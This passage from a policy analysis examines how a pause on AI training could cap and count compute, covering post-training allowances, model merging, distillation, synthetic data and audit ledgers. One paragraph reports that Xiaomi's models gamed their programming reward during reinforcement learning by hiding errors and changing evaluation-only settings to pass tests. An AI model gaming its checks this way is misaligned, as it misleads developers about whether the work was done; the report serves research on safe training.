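The rerun is only partly a fair comparison, because OpenAI found the final design by working on the original for ten months, and a developer facing a cap for the first time would not have that design. Dota is also a special case, since the surgery repeatedly changed the system itself. Moonshot and DeepSeek mostly kept their language models' architecture and added more data, so less of their earlier compute was probably wasted. The total counted under a cumulative cap is therefore a more reliable guide to capability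 when a model has changed little between stages.

### The limit set by a model's size

Adding data to a model of fixed size brings smaller and smaller improvements. In the scaling law from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, one part of the loss shrinks as the training data grows, but another shrinks only when the model gets larger. Liew and Kato's formula, when they extended it to cover models of different sizes, contained the same kind of term. So a 30-billion-parameter model can't keep improving forever, however many legal runs its developer performs.

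This limits small models that already exist, but a developer that expects a per-run cap can plan for it by choosing a larger model. Suppose it intends to train one model in ten runs of 1e24 FLOP each, for a total of 1e25. If the model has 30 billion active parameters, that is enough compute to train on about 56 trillion tokens, or 1,850 per parameter. This is more than ten times the ratio in the first run of the running example, and the developer might struggle to find so much good text. With 100 billion active parameters, the same compute is enough for about 17 trillion tokens, close to what Moonshot and DeepSeek used in a single stage.

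The larger model would be a poor product after its first run because it would have seen only 1.7 trillion tokens. A developer in a hurry would therefore choose a smaller model, and the per-run cap would limit capability for longer. A government or company that can wait would choose the larger one.

### Enlarging a trained model

A developer can also add parameters later. One method, stacking, makes the network deeper by placing copies of its existing layers on top. Another widens each layer, with starting values chosen so that the larger model at first behaves just like the old one. Either way, the new model starts with much of what the old one learned.

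Pistillo and Villalobos review studies of such methods and report savings of 20 to 76 per cent of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. The savings vary with both the method and the model. One method saved 45 per cent on BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, but only 23 per cent on a medium-sized version of GPT-2. Another saved 76 per cent on an image model, 60 per cent on a small GPT model and 39 per cent on BERT-Base.

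If enlargement saves a share s of the compute, a run of a given size does the work of a run 1/(1 − s) times as large:

| Compute saved | A run of 1e24 FLOP on an enlarged model is worth |
|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 1.25e24 |
| 50 per cent | 2e24 |
| 76 per cent | 4.2e24 |

To compensate, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest lowering the legal threshold for enlarged models from 1e26 operations to 5e25, or to 2e25 if regulators want to account for the largest compute savings.

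The figures probably overstate the benefit for models as heavily trained as today's. Liew and Kato found that saturation was much stronger in enlarged models than in those that stayed the same size. They compared a 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with one they made by stacking a model half as large. The stacked model was ahead at first, but the one trained from scratch overtook it with further training. The comparison didn't count the compute used in the stacked model's first stage, so the stacked model had used more compute in total and still did worse.

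This makes enlarging the model a gamble for the developer in the running example. If it doubles the model to 60 billion active parameters, each token takes twice as much compute, and a run of 1e24 FLOP covers 2.8 trillion tokens. The lineage total would be 1.9e24 FLOP. If enlarging the model saved 50 per cent, the result would be about as good as a single run of 2e24 FLOP, close to the lineage total. With a saving of 20 per cent, the total would overstate the model's capability by about half, and with 76 per cent it would understate it by more than half. A saving near the lower end of this range seems more likely, because the original model had already trained on 167 tokens per active parameter.

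## Further training of models already above the cap

The developer in the running example starts below the cap, but many existing models would be above it on the first day of a pause. MIRI puts DeepSeek-R1 at about 4e24 FLOP and gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, at about 5e24. Llama 3.1 405B took about 4e25. Nobody can undo that training, so the drafters have to decide how much more to allow. For a model the size of R1, the rules give very different answers:

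| Rule | Further training allowed on a 4e24 model |
|---|---|
| Cumulative cap of 1e24 | None |
| Cumulative cap of 1e24, counting only from a start date | 1e24 in all |
| Per-run cap of 1e24 | 1e24 in each run, for any number of runs |
| Increment cap of one third of the original training | 1.33e24 in all |
| Increment cap of 1e23 | 1e23 in all |

A cumulative cap with no start date would forbid further training of a model already above it, even to fix a safety problem. Suppose users discover that R1 explains how to make a nerve agent if they phrase the request as a poem. DeepSeek could filter the model's answers or change its system prompt, since neither affects the parameters, but it could not train the model to refuse. People running downloaded copies without the filter could legally keep using the flawed version. DeepSeek could get back under the cap by starting from an earlier checkpoint,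 but only one from the first quarter of R1's training, which would be a much worse model.

A per-run cap has the opposite fault, because DeepSeek could double R1's training compute in four legal runs and then continue.

Counting only compute used after a start date avoids both problems, and auditors don't need to know how much the original training took. But announcing the date in advance would encourage companies to train as much as possible beforehand. Drafters could backdate the start to the day negotiations became public, although companies might then have used up the allowance for some models before the treaty took effect.

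A pause also needs a rule for training runs already in progress. Under the post-training limit that Scher and colleagues set for older models, a company that had completed 3e25 FLOP of a planned 1e26 would presumably have to stop, and could then continue only in approved runs of at most 1e23 FLOP.

### What an allowance of 1e23 is worth

As a share of an old model's training, that limit is very small:

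| Original training | 1e23 as a share of it | Runs of 1e23 needed to double it | One third of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4e24 | 2.5 per cent | 40 | 1.3e24 |
| 4e25 | 0.25 per cent | 400 | 1.3e25 |
| 1e26 | 0.1 per cent | 1,000 | 3.3e25 |

If the allowance covers the model as a whole, developers can add no more than these small shares in total. If it covers each run, as in MIRI's draft, a developer can keep training the model for as long as inspectors approve its applications. A cluster of 10,000 H100s performs 1e23 FLOP in just under three hours, so the forty runs needed to double the training compute of a 4e24 FLOP model would take about five days of computing.

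Applying the European Commission's one-third figure to old models would favour the largest ones, as the last column shows. A company with a model trained with 1e26 FLOP could add 3.3e25 FLOP, which is 33 times what the pause would allow anyone to use for a new model. A fixed allowance would let every old model add the same amount.

Drafters could also combine a fixed allowance with a cumulative cap. If T is the compute a model had used by the start date, L is the cap and a is the allowance, then

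headroom = the larger of (L − T) and a.

If L is 1e24 and a is 1e23, a model that had used 5e23 could receive up to 5e23 more, and any model at 9e23 or above could receive up to 1e23 more. Only a developer that wanted to add more than 1e23 would have to prove how much compute its model had already used.

### A lower estimate for DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 is a good test of whether an addition as small as 2.5 per cent can matter, because post-training turned an ordinary language model, DeepSeek-V3, into one that roughly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model of the time.

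The figure from Erben and colleagues, that about 20 per cent of R1's compute went to post-training, goes back to an Epoch AI estimate from early 2025. It multiplies 8,000 training steps by 1,024 questions a step, 64 answers to each question and 4,000 tokens an answer. With 37 billion active parameters and 8 FLOP per parameter per token, to cover generating the answers as well as learning from them, the total is

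8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 × (37 × 10⁹) × 8 ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP,

or about a fifth of V3's pre-training. DeepSeek had not published the numbers of questions and answers, so Epoch AI took them from the company's earlier work and warned that the true cost could be half as much.

It now looks lower than that. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek used 101,000 chip-hours to train R1-Zero, a preliminary model whose answers went into R1's training data, then 5,000 to prepare data and 41,000 to train R1 itself. The total of 147,000 is about 5.5 per cent of the 2.66 million chip-hours that Epoch AI calculates for V3's pre-training. R1's own training was 1.5 per cent.

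The share of FLOP is probably lower still, because chips are idle more of the time during reinforcement learning. In a separate study of AI companies' spending, Epoch AI assumes chips run at 5 to 20 per cent of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, against 15 to 35 per cent in pre-training. At 5 to 20 per cent of a peak of 990 trillion operations a second, 147,000 chip-hours come to between 2.6e22 and 1.05e23 FLOP.

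An allowance of 1e23 would therefore probably have covered everything DeepSeek did to turn V3 into R1. The 15 per cent exemption that Pistillo and Villalobos propose would probably have covered it too, although R1 appeared to exceed that exemption on the older estimate. The training improved performance substantially. R1-Zero's accuracy on the hardest of the five levels in MATH, a collection of competition problems, rose from about 55 to 90 per cent during its training.

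### Fine-tuning and preference training

Other kinds of post-training take far less compute. In *TinyGSM* (2023), fine-tuning on 12.3 million synthetic problems, or 1.8 billion tokens, raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics from 45 to 68 per cent with about 2 per cent more compute. One pass through the data takes about 1.4e19 FLOP, so 1e23 FLOP would be enough for about 7,000 passes. The developers then trained a second model of the same size to choose the best of the first one's answers, which raised the score to 81.5 per cent without changing the first model's parameters.

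The 2 per cent figure excludes the compute used to write the problems, and the gain is on a single kind of test. Erben and colleagues observe that small models trained this way still seem less flexible than larger ones across different fields.

Their cheapest example is preference training, in which the software shows a model pairs of answers and makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. For Tülu 405B, a version of Llama 3.1 405B from the Allen Institute for AI, they count 150 million tokens. Each token takes six operations per parameter for training and two to run a frozen copy of the model for comparison:

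8 × (405 × 10⁹) × (150 × 10⁶) ≈ 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

This is about 0.001 per cent of Llama's original training, and 200 such rounds would fit into 1e23. Erben and colleagues report that the model's average score across a set of tests rose from 58.2 to 61.2, a gain they consider marginal.

Those scores may belong to a smaller model. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports an average of 57.2 for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu before preference training, and the experiments in *Tulu 3* (2024) start from an early version that averaged 55.7. If the scores come from the 8-billion-parameter model, the same amount of preference training would have taken only about 1e19 FLOP.

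An average can also hide larger changes on individual tests. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* describes preference training that raised the small Tülu's average from 57.2 to 63.4. Its score on MATH rose from 31.2 to 42.6, while its score on one programming test fell from 86.2 to 84.4. The better answers in the training pairs came from a model with 3 billion parameters and the worse ones from a model with 1.5 billion, so neither came from a powerful teacher.

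The training method can matter more than the amount of compute. *Olmo 3* (2025), another report from the Allen Institute, found that further fine-tuning on good answers lowered the model's score on every test. Preference training on those same answers, paired with worse ones from a weaker model, improved its mathematics and programming. Reinforcement learning after that gave the best overall results, so gains from small stages can build on one another.

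Erben and colleagues would let companies leave techniques out of their detailed records if those techniques together use less than 20 per cent of a model's compute. This makes sense for the EU's threshold, where a small error rarely changes which side a model falls on. Under a pause, it would exempt up to 2e25 FLOP for a model trained with 1e26 FLOP, which is twenty times the cap, and companies could leave out every example above. But Erben and colleagues also say regulators should be able to demand a count for smaller techniques, and they name preference training as one that could improve dangerous skills with very little compute.

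### Reinforcement learning since R1

Companies have greatly increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, cite a more than tenfold rise between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, and a similar one between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4. They also measured what the extra compute achieves, in experiments that took more than 400,000 chip-hours. The results fit an S-shaped curve:

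gain = (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, and A is the ceiling it approaches. C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, C_mid is the amount that brings half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Their best method had a B of about 2. At that value, a developer gets 80 per cent of the possible gain at twice C_mid and 94 per cent at four times C_mid.

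A model that has already been through a lot of reinforcement learning should therefore gain little from more of it. But the curve holds only for a fixed model and training data, so a developer that uses its allowance to teach a new skill starts on a new curve. Better methods can also raise the curve's ceiling. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 by calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision.

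Larger models also seem to learn more from the same compute. A mixture-of-experts model in the same study overtook an 8-billion-parameter model after using one sixth as much compute for reinforcement learning. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. The advantage of size levels off among the largest of these, however, and the 32-billion-parameter model was at first ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one. So an allowance of 1e23 may do more for a 1e26 model than for a 4e24 model, even though it is a much smaller share of the original training.

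*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes the further training of two models, Pro and Flash. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for Pro, whose score on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. Flash rose from 48.7 to 65.7 for $0.9 million. Flash had used a little over half as much compute as Pro in pre-training, but it finished well above Pro's starting score. The average score on tests of programming with three software tools that Xiaomi had left out of one round of training also rose, from about 50 to 66 per cent.

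Pro has 42 billion active parameters, and its pre-training on 30 trillion tokens took about 7.6e24 FLOP. Xiaomi charts 30 steps of reinforcement learning, each with 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens. At 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, those steps took about 3e22 FLOP, or 0.4 per cent of the pre-training compute.

The cost suggests a much higher figure. MIRI estimates that 1e24 FLOP costs around a million dollars if chips run at half their peak speed. At the 5 to 20 per cent of peak speed that Epoch AI assumes, $2.6 million would buy between 2.6e23 and 1e24 FLOP. Part of the gap is compute that the token count leaves out, such as grading, very long texts and attempts that Xiaomi generated and discarded. Xiaomi's chips may also have spent more time waiting than Epoch AI assumes. Depending on what a regulator counted, the run might have used anywhere from a third of a 1e23 FLOP allowance to ten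 times that allowance.

MIRI recommends keeping AI below today's frontier as a precaution, but these results suggest that its plan may not do so. The plan's cap on new models is low enough for now. However, its post-training limit would also allow up to 1e23 FLOP of further training on existing frontier models, which appears to be enough to make some of them considerably better. The plan's list of approved techniques would exclude new methods, but the methods that produced R1 are already public.

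### Exempting safety training

A lower allowance would reduce these gains but also leave less compute for repairs. One option is to set the allowance at or near zero and exempt training that makes a model safer. MIRI's draft could allow this, because its technical body may grant exceptions for "safety evaluations", medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities that the body's head considers safe, subject to a veto by the United States or China. Safety evaluations only test models, so an exemption for safety training would have to fall under the last category.

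Erben and colleagues advise counting safety training toward a compute total. They argue that it is often hard to distinguish from capability training, and that safety techniques can themselves make a model more capable. Preference training supports their argument, because developers commonly use it to make models helpful and harmless, and it also raised the small Tülu model's score on MATH by 11 points.

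Xiaomi's experience shows how closely safety training and capability training can be connected. During reinforcement learning on programming tasks, its models found ways to pass the tests without doing the work properly, for instance by hiding errors or changing settings that affected only the evaluation. Xiaomi added an AI grader that compared the solutions and gave less credit to poor ones. A developer could honestly describe this as safety training, since it discourages cheating. But in a comparison on Flash, the grader also helped the model keep improving on DeepSWE, while the model trained without it wrote longer and longer answers and struggled to improve further.

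Some training for better behavior reduces capability. R1-Zero tended to mix languages in its reasoning, which made the reasoning hard to read. When DeepSeek rewarded a smaller model for keeping to one language, the model's mathematics stayed about the same and its programming became slightly worse. Inspectors might reasonably exempt training of that kind, but they would only know whether it had reduced capability after testing the resulting model.

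A small allowance for any purpose is easier to enforce, because inspectors don't have to judge a developer's motives. An allowance of 1e22 FLOP would cover twenty rounds of preference training on a model as large as Tülu 405B, at 5e20 FLOP a round. It would also probably rule out another R1, whose post-training took at least 2.6e22 FLOP on the estimate above. But 1e22 FLOP is too little to keep a large model's knowledge up to date through training. Training Llama 3.1 405B on 10 billion tokens of recent text takes 2.4e22 FLOP, so its owner would have to supply new facts in other ways, such as by giving the model access to a search engine.

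Any allowance large enough for repairs would still permit some dangerous improvements, since *TinyGSM* achieved its gain with a tiny fraction of 1e22. If a developer needed more than the allowance to fix a serious flaw, inspectors could approve a larger run on the condition that they test the model before and after, and reject the new version if its dangerous skills have improved. This would judge the training by its results rather than its stated purpose. But it depends on tests that MIRI considers unreliable, partly because evaluators often fail to draw out everything a model can do, so a safety fix could still include an undetected improvement in hacking.

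## Which earlier models count

A cumulative cap is simple to apply to a chain of training runs, but many models have more complicated origins. Developers average two models, build one large model out of several smaller ones, or train a model on text that another model generated. In each case, the cap's drafters must decide how much of the older models' compute counts toward the new model's total. An increment cap with a fixed baseline raises the same problem.

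Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6e23 FLOP. It makes two copies and trains one on code and the other on mathematics, using 2e23 FLOP for each. It then merges the two copies and trains the merged model with another 1e23 FLOP on the outputs of a more powerful model, the teacher. The teacher predates the pause and took 5e24 FLOP to train. Running it to produce the outputs takes 5e22 FLOP.

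The largest single run is 6e23 FLOP, so a per-run cap of 1e24 allows every run, though MIRI's separate limit of 1e23 on post-training would forbid both branches. Under a cumulative cap of 1e24, whether the model is legal depends on the counting rule, since plausible rules give totals from 9e23 to more than 6e24.

### Two questions about each computation

The most detailed counting rules come from Erben and colleagues, who wrote them to help the EU apply the AI Act's threshold of 1e25 FLOP. They count a computation if the answer to either of these questions is yes:

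1. Does it directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create training inputs that depend on the model's current state?

Ordinary training meets the first condition, and AlphaGo Zero's games against itself meet the second. Erben and colleagues treat a computation's output like a dataset, and leave out the compute used to produce it, if other developers could use that output equally well for their own models.

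Erben and colleagues work through preference training for Tülu 405B as an example. Tülu's developers collected answers from a pool of models, had another model grade them, and paired better answers with worse ones. Erben and colleagues exclude all of that work because anyone could train on the pairs. They include the training itself. They also include running a frozen copy of Tülu to calculate how likely it was to give each answer before the training began, because those probabilities are of no use for training any other model.

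Developers could exploit the second question. Some of the answers in Tülu's data came from an earlier checkpoint of Tülu, and the study still classes them as reusable. A developer doing reinforcement learning could similarly have its model write a large batch of answers and train on them later. Writing an answer takes about two operations per parameter per token and training on it takes six, so the developer could argue that the compute spent on writing, a quarter of the total, no longer counts.

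The study's exemption for techniques that together use less than 20 per cent of a model's compute would also help the developer. In the example, the final stage and the teacher's outputs take 1.5e23 FLOP, or 13 per cent of the 1.15e24 total. Excluding them brings the total to exactly 1e24, so the model is legal unless a regulator knows to ask about them.

### Merged models and mixtures of experts

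If the developer averages the two branches' parameters, the total before the final stage is 1e24 FLOP under Erben and colleagues' rule that a shared base counts once. They apply the same principle when a developer averages several checkpoints from a single run. If the checkpoints were saved after 7e23, 8e23 and 9e23 FLOP, the total is 9e23 FLOP rather than 2.4e24, because each checkpoint's total already includes the compute used to reach the one before it.

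Even if the base is counted only once, total compute probably overstates what a merged model can do. Erben and colleagues point out that merging adds compute faster than it adds capability, and they worry that strict counting would discourage a technique that some companies use routinely. A cap could also catch harmless merges. If someone averaged ten versions of a 9e23 model, each fine-tuned with 1.5e22, the total would be 1.05e24, though no version had changed much. They could get back under the cap by leaving out four versions.

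The developer could instead build a mixture of experts, keeping layers from both branches side by side and training a small router to choose which of them handle each token. In this case, Erben and colleagues count only the training compute of the component with the most training, which is 8e23 for either branch. They compare a mixture to an ensemble, in which several models answer a question and software selects the best answer. An ensemble changes no parameters and can rarely do anything that none of its members can. In their view, a mixture also draws mainly on abilities that its components already have.

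This is a weak rule for a cap. Suppose the developer trains ten branches from the same 6e23 FLOP base, using 3e23 FLOP for each. Training would take 3.6e24 FLOP in total, but a mixture of all ten would count as 9e23, and adding more branches would not raise that count. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that developers could hide compute this way. They recommend the rule for practicality, given that they have seen no sign of anyone doing so. They say regulators may need to reconsider if that changes.

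The rule also treats similar models differently. Averaging blends the two branches, while a mixture of experts can keep the specialised layers of each intact, yet the rule assigns the mixture a lower compute total. If a developer joins a language model to a separately trained image model, the study adds their compute. A language model of 8e23 joined to an image model of 3e23 would therefore exceed the cap, but two language models of those sizes would not if the developer called the result a mixture of experts.

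The European Commission did not adopt the exception for mixtures. Under the annex to its guidelines, a provider that combines or reuses existing parameters must include the compute used to train them. On that reading, the two branches total 1e24 however the developer combines them.

### Learning from a teacher

In distillation, a student model often learns from the teacher model's probability for every possible next token, which provides more information than a single correct answer would. Epoch AI notes that this process uses compute to train the teacher, run it to produce outputs and train the student, but that policies typically count only the compute used to train the student.

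*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives a formula for the total. With two operations per parameter for each forward pass, it becomes

total FLOP ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T.

N_S and N_T are the student's and teacher's active parameters, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they are trained on. The three terms are the compute used to train the student, produce the teacher's outputs and train the teacher. The paper drops the last term when the teacher already exists, and the middle one when the developer can store the outputs and reuse them for many students. Those choices make sense for budgeting a project but are less suitable for a cap, because a student learns as much from an old teacher as from one trained specially for it.

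Erben and colleagues count the student's training and the teacher's outputs, but not the teacher's training. They argue that nobody can reliably work out how much of a teacher's training compute has reached a student. Even if tests showed how much the teacher had improved the student, a regulator would have no good way to convert that improvement into FLOP.

Counting only the compute used to produce the teacher's outputs can still add a good deal to the student's total. By the formula, producing them takes N_T ÷ (3 × N_S) times as much compute as the student's training. In the example this ratio is one half, so the teacher has 1.5 times as many active parameters as the student. If the teacher had ten times as many as the student, producing the outputs would take 3.3e23 FLOP, more than three times the compute of the training stage that used them.

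This holds only if the teacher processes every token that the student trains on in that stage. Developers can also distil a model from a much smaller set of written answers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, mention Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. Suppose each exchange had 2,000 tokens and the teacher had 100 billion active parameters. Producing them all would take

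2 × (100 × 10⁹) × (13 × 10⁶ × 2,000) = 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP,

or about half a per cent of a 1e24 cap. Training a 30-billion-parameter student on them once would take another 4.7e21, less than the 1e22 at which MIRI's draft starts to require approval. A count of the teacher's outputs would barely register a campaign of this size.

### Synthetic data

Erben and colleagues recommend excluding the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning text a teacher model writes for a student to train on, if other developers could reuse that data. Unlike the teacher's probabilities, text can circulate for years and end up in many models, and an auditor can't easily tell which parts of a dataset were written by a model, let alone which model. UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference data, contains answers from 17 models, many of them with undisclosed training compute. Erben and colleagues also want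 a company that generates its own data to have the same compute total as one that buys it.

Another difficulty is that developers often generate far more text than they keep. A model might write ten or a hundred answers for each one the developer keeps, so the compute behind each training example depends on how selective the developer was.

The study counts the computation that produces a teacher's probabilities but not its text, a distinction that is hard to defend. A developer can store the probabilities and use them to train several students, as *Distillation Scaling Laws* assumes in one of its scenarios, so they can be just as reusable as text. In the example, the developer could avoid counting 5e22 by asking the teacher for written answers instead.

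Excluding synthetic data also conflicts with Recital 111 of the AI Act, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this, and the European Commission followed the recital in its final guidelines of July 2025. If a provider trains a model on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, it must count the compute used to generate that data, including any data it discarded. If it generated 100 samples and selected ten, it counts the compute for all 100. Including discarded samples can raise the total considerably. If the 5e22 in the example covered only the one in ten outputs that the developer kept, the teacher's outputs would count as 5e23 and the model's total would be 1.6e24.

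Providers don't have to count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because that data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. They can also leave out the compute used to train a teacher, even if the teacher is an earlier version of the same model, and to train reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. These rules on synthetic data apply when a provider checks whether it has passed the 1e25 threshold for systemic risk. For other purposes, such as the 1e23 threshold for general-purpose models, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters.

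Because public data is exempt, a developer could lower its total by publishing its synthetic data. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25 per cent as much compute as the model's pre-training, which it considers an extreme case. A developer with the same proportions that used 8.4e23 on pre-training would have a total of 1.05e24 if it kept the data private and 8.4e23 if it published the data first. Publishing does have a drawback for the developer, because competitors get the data too. Drafters could prevent this by making developers count any synthetic data they generated or commissioned, whether or not they later released it.

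Some uses of older models don't fit any of these categories. Developers use models to filter their data and judge its quality. Epoch AI describes how Moonshot used models to build whole training environments for Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and scoring rules. The new model never trains on the judgements, but they determine what it learns from. Counting all these influences would require something close to Dalrymple's compute graph.

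### Failed experiments

Developers also try out ideas on models that they later discard. Erben and colleagues don't count the compute used in these experiments because it contributes to the field's general progress rather than to any one model's parameters. The European Commission doesn't count it either, as long as the experiments improved the final model only through what people learned from them.

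The excluded amount is large. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on final training runs with their total spending on compute for research and development. Final runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of the total at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 per cent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. The remaining work's share of FLOP is probably smaller than its share of spending, because experiments keep chips less busy. The remaining spending also includes synthetic data, part of which the Commission would count.

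Excluding experiments is still reasonable under a cap. A rival that reads about a successful experiment gets much of the benefit without repeating the work, so counting experiments would give the inventor's model a higher compute total than an equally capable copy. Drafters who want to slow research can limit it directly. The exemption should cover only separate experiments, not a discarded model whose answers or scores are used to train the final model, because that model has served as a teacher.

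### How much compute a teacher saves

The more a student gains from having a teacher, the more it matters that a cap leaves out the teacher's training. Pistillo and Villalobos collected figures on distillation and two related reinforcement learning techniques, kickstarting and reincarnation. A kickstarted student can surpass its teacher, and reincarnation uses a previously trained system to speed up the training of a new one.

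| Model or technique | Reported result |
|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 7.5 times smaller than its teacher |
| Orca | About a tenth of ChatGPT's compute |
| MiniMA | 50 times less compute |
| MiniLLM | Same performance as undistilled models with 60 per cent less compute |
| Kickstarting | Same performance in about a tenth of the steps |
| Reincarnation | 10 to 15 times less compute to match the old system, 2 to 5 times less to surpass it |

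They conclude from these that reusing models can reduce compute up to about tenfold. The evidence for such a large saving is weaker for language models. A student a tenth of its teacher's size may be less capable than its teacher. DistilBERT, a small language model, used 3 per cent of its teacher's training compute and, Epoch AI reports, kept 97 per cent of the teacher's capabilities, but training a slightly worse model without a teacher would also take less than the teacher's full compute. It is more useful to compare a student with a similar model trained without a teacher. MiniLLM's figure is based on that comparison, and its 60 per cent saving means that a distilled run is equivalent to an ordinary run two and a half times as large. The tenfold savings for kickstarting and reincarnation are measured at equal performance, but for systems trained by reinforcement learning rather than for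 general language models.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that a regulator could either apply its rules to any student model whose teacher was above the threshold, or lower the threshold for reused models in proportion to the compute saved. With a tenfold saving, the American threshold of the time would have fallen from 1e26 to 1e25 FLOP and the EU's from 1e25 to 1e24. They thought enforcement would be manageable because fewer than 40 organisations had trained models above 1e24 FLOP, but added that distillation is cheap enough that this number could grow quickly; Orca, for example, was developed by six people.

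In a pause, the tenfold adjustment would reduce a cap of 1e24 to 1e23 for any model that had learned from a teacher. A developer that used a teacher for 1 per cent of its training would lose nine tenths of its allowance. It would be fairer to adjust only the compute in the distilled stage. If MiniLLM's saving is typical, the final stage in the example would count as 2.5e23 instead of 1e23, and the teacher's outputs would not be counted separately. The merged model's total would then be 1.25e24. The mixture of experts would exceed the cap, at 1.05e24, even if counted by its largest component.

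### Counting for a ban

These are the totals for the example under the main rules:

| Counting rule | Branches merged | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Erben and colleagues, if the teacher supplies probabilities | 1.15e24 | 9.5e23 |
| Erben and colleagues, if the teacher writes reusable text | 1.1e24 | 9e23 |
| European Commission, if the outputs are private | 1.15e24 | 1.15e24 |
| European Commission, if the outputs are public | 1.1e24 | 1.1e24 |
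| Erben and colleagues, with the teacher's training added | 6.15e24 | 5.95e24 |

Erben and colleagues designed their rules to single out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny. If a dangerous model falls below the EU's threshold, the Commission can still designate it as a systemic risk, so an undercount need not be serious. A cap on its own has no such fallback. Anyone near the limit would also look for the way to build a model that minimizes its counted compute, and a mixture of experts is an easy choice. A ban should therefore add up the branches of a mixture just as it does for merged models, and count the teacher's outputs whether they are probabilities or private text. Both versions of the model in the example then come to 1.15e24 and are illegal.

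Adding the teacher's training compute as well would go too far as a general rule. A student's total would include the same 5e24 FLOP whether it had learned from a trillion of the teacher's tokens or a thousand. Because AI-written text is now common online, a strict version of the rule would also prohibit most new models trained on recent web pages.

But the omission matters more under a pause than it does in the EU. The AI Act imposes duties on the developer of a teacher model above the threshold, whether or not the student model is covered. Under a pause, existing powerful models would remain in use, and their owners could transfer much of what those models had learned to new models below the cap. Companies already do this with their own models. Epoch AI notes that Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

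The first remedy from Pistillo and Villalobos suits this problem better than a larger total. A pause could forbid developers from training new models on outputs they had obtained for that purpose from any model above the cap. Inspectors would need to know only that the teacher's training compute was above the 1e24 cap. The training run in the example would break this rule too, because its teacher was trained with five times the compute the cap allows.

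Such a rule would also forbid some ordinary training. Developers often use a strong model, such as GPT-4o in Erben and colleagues' example, to grade answers for preference training, including training that makes a model safer. Drafters could allow up to 1e21 FLOP of training on a powerful teacher's outputs. That would permit preference training on the scale of Tülu 405B, at 5e20 FLOP, but not the 4.7e21 FLOP needed to train on 13 million exchanges. It would still allow some large gains, since the fine-tuning in *TinyGSM* took only 1.4e19 FLOP.

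American legislators have moved away from counting the teacher model in distillation as an earlier model. New York's RAISE Act originally covered any model distilled from a frontier model, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed an amendment removing that clause in March 2026, before the law was due to take effect in January 2027. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, counts a model's original training and later modifications, but its definition does not mention distillation.

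Congress has treated distillation as a form of theft. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously advanced a bill against foreign companies that extract capabilities from American models. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) supports the bill in principle but considers it too broad, partly because it relies on violations of terms of service. Such a law would protect the owner of the teacher model but would not stop that owner from distilling the model itself. Under a pause, the companies with the most powerful existing models would have the most to gain from doing so.

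A rule against powerful teachers would still allow a chain of weaker ones. Suppose a developer trains a model from scratch with 9e23 FLOP, spends 5e22 running it to generate private data, and trains a new model of the same size on that data. After five models and four rounds of data, the developer has used 4.7e24 FLOP, but the fifth model's total, counting only its own training and the last round of data, is 9.5e23. Dalrymple's compute graph would count all of it. It's unclear how much the fifth model would gain, because the evidence on savings from distillation mostly concerns small students with larger teachers. A teacher no larger than its student probably helps less, so drafters could begin with the simpler rule and test whether later generations improve.

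## What developers must record and what auditors can check

To apply any of these counting rules, a regulator has to know which runs went into a model and how much compute each one used. Most of that information is in the developer's own files. An auditor can check a per-run cap one run at a time, but a cumulative cap also requires records that link each run to the earlier runs it built on, so that the auditor can trace a finished model back to its random initial weights.

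### A ledger of training runs

The developer could keep a ledger with one entry for every run. The two kinds of cap require different parts of it:

| Recorded for each run | Per-run cap | Cumulative cap |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint and its fingerprint | Not needed | Needed to find the earlier total |
| Data | Needed to check the number of tokens | Also needed to find other models' outputs |
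| Code and settings | Needed to check the plan | Needed to check the plan |
| Chips, hours and utilisation | Needed to check the FLOP | Needed to check the FLOP |
| FLOP | Compared with the cap | Added to the earlier total |
| Resulting checkpoints and their fingerprints | Not needed once the run has passed its audit | Needed for as long as anyone trains from them |

A fingerprint here is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same string, and nobody can feasibly make a different file that produces the same one. An auditor can therefore confirm that two checkpoints are identical by comparing a few dozen characters.

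Suppose the developer in the running example has made three entries under a cumulative cap of 1e24 FLOP and wants to add a fourth:

| Run | Starts from | FLOP added | Lineage total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random values | 9e23 | 9e23 | Model A |
| 2 | Model A | 6e22 | 9.6e23 | Model B (medicine) |
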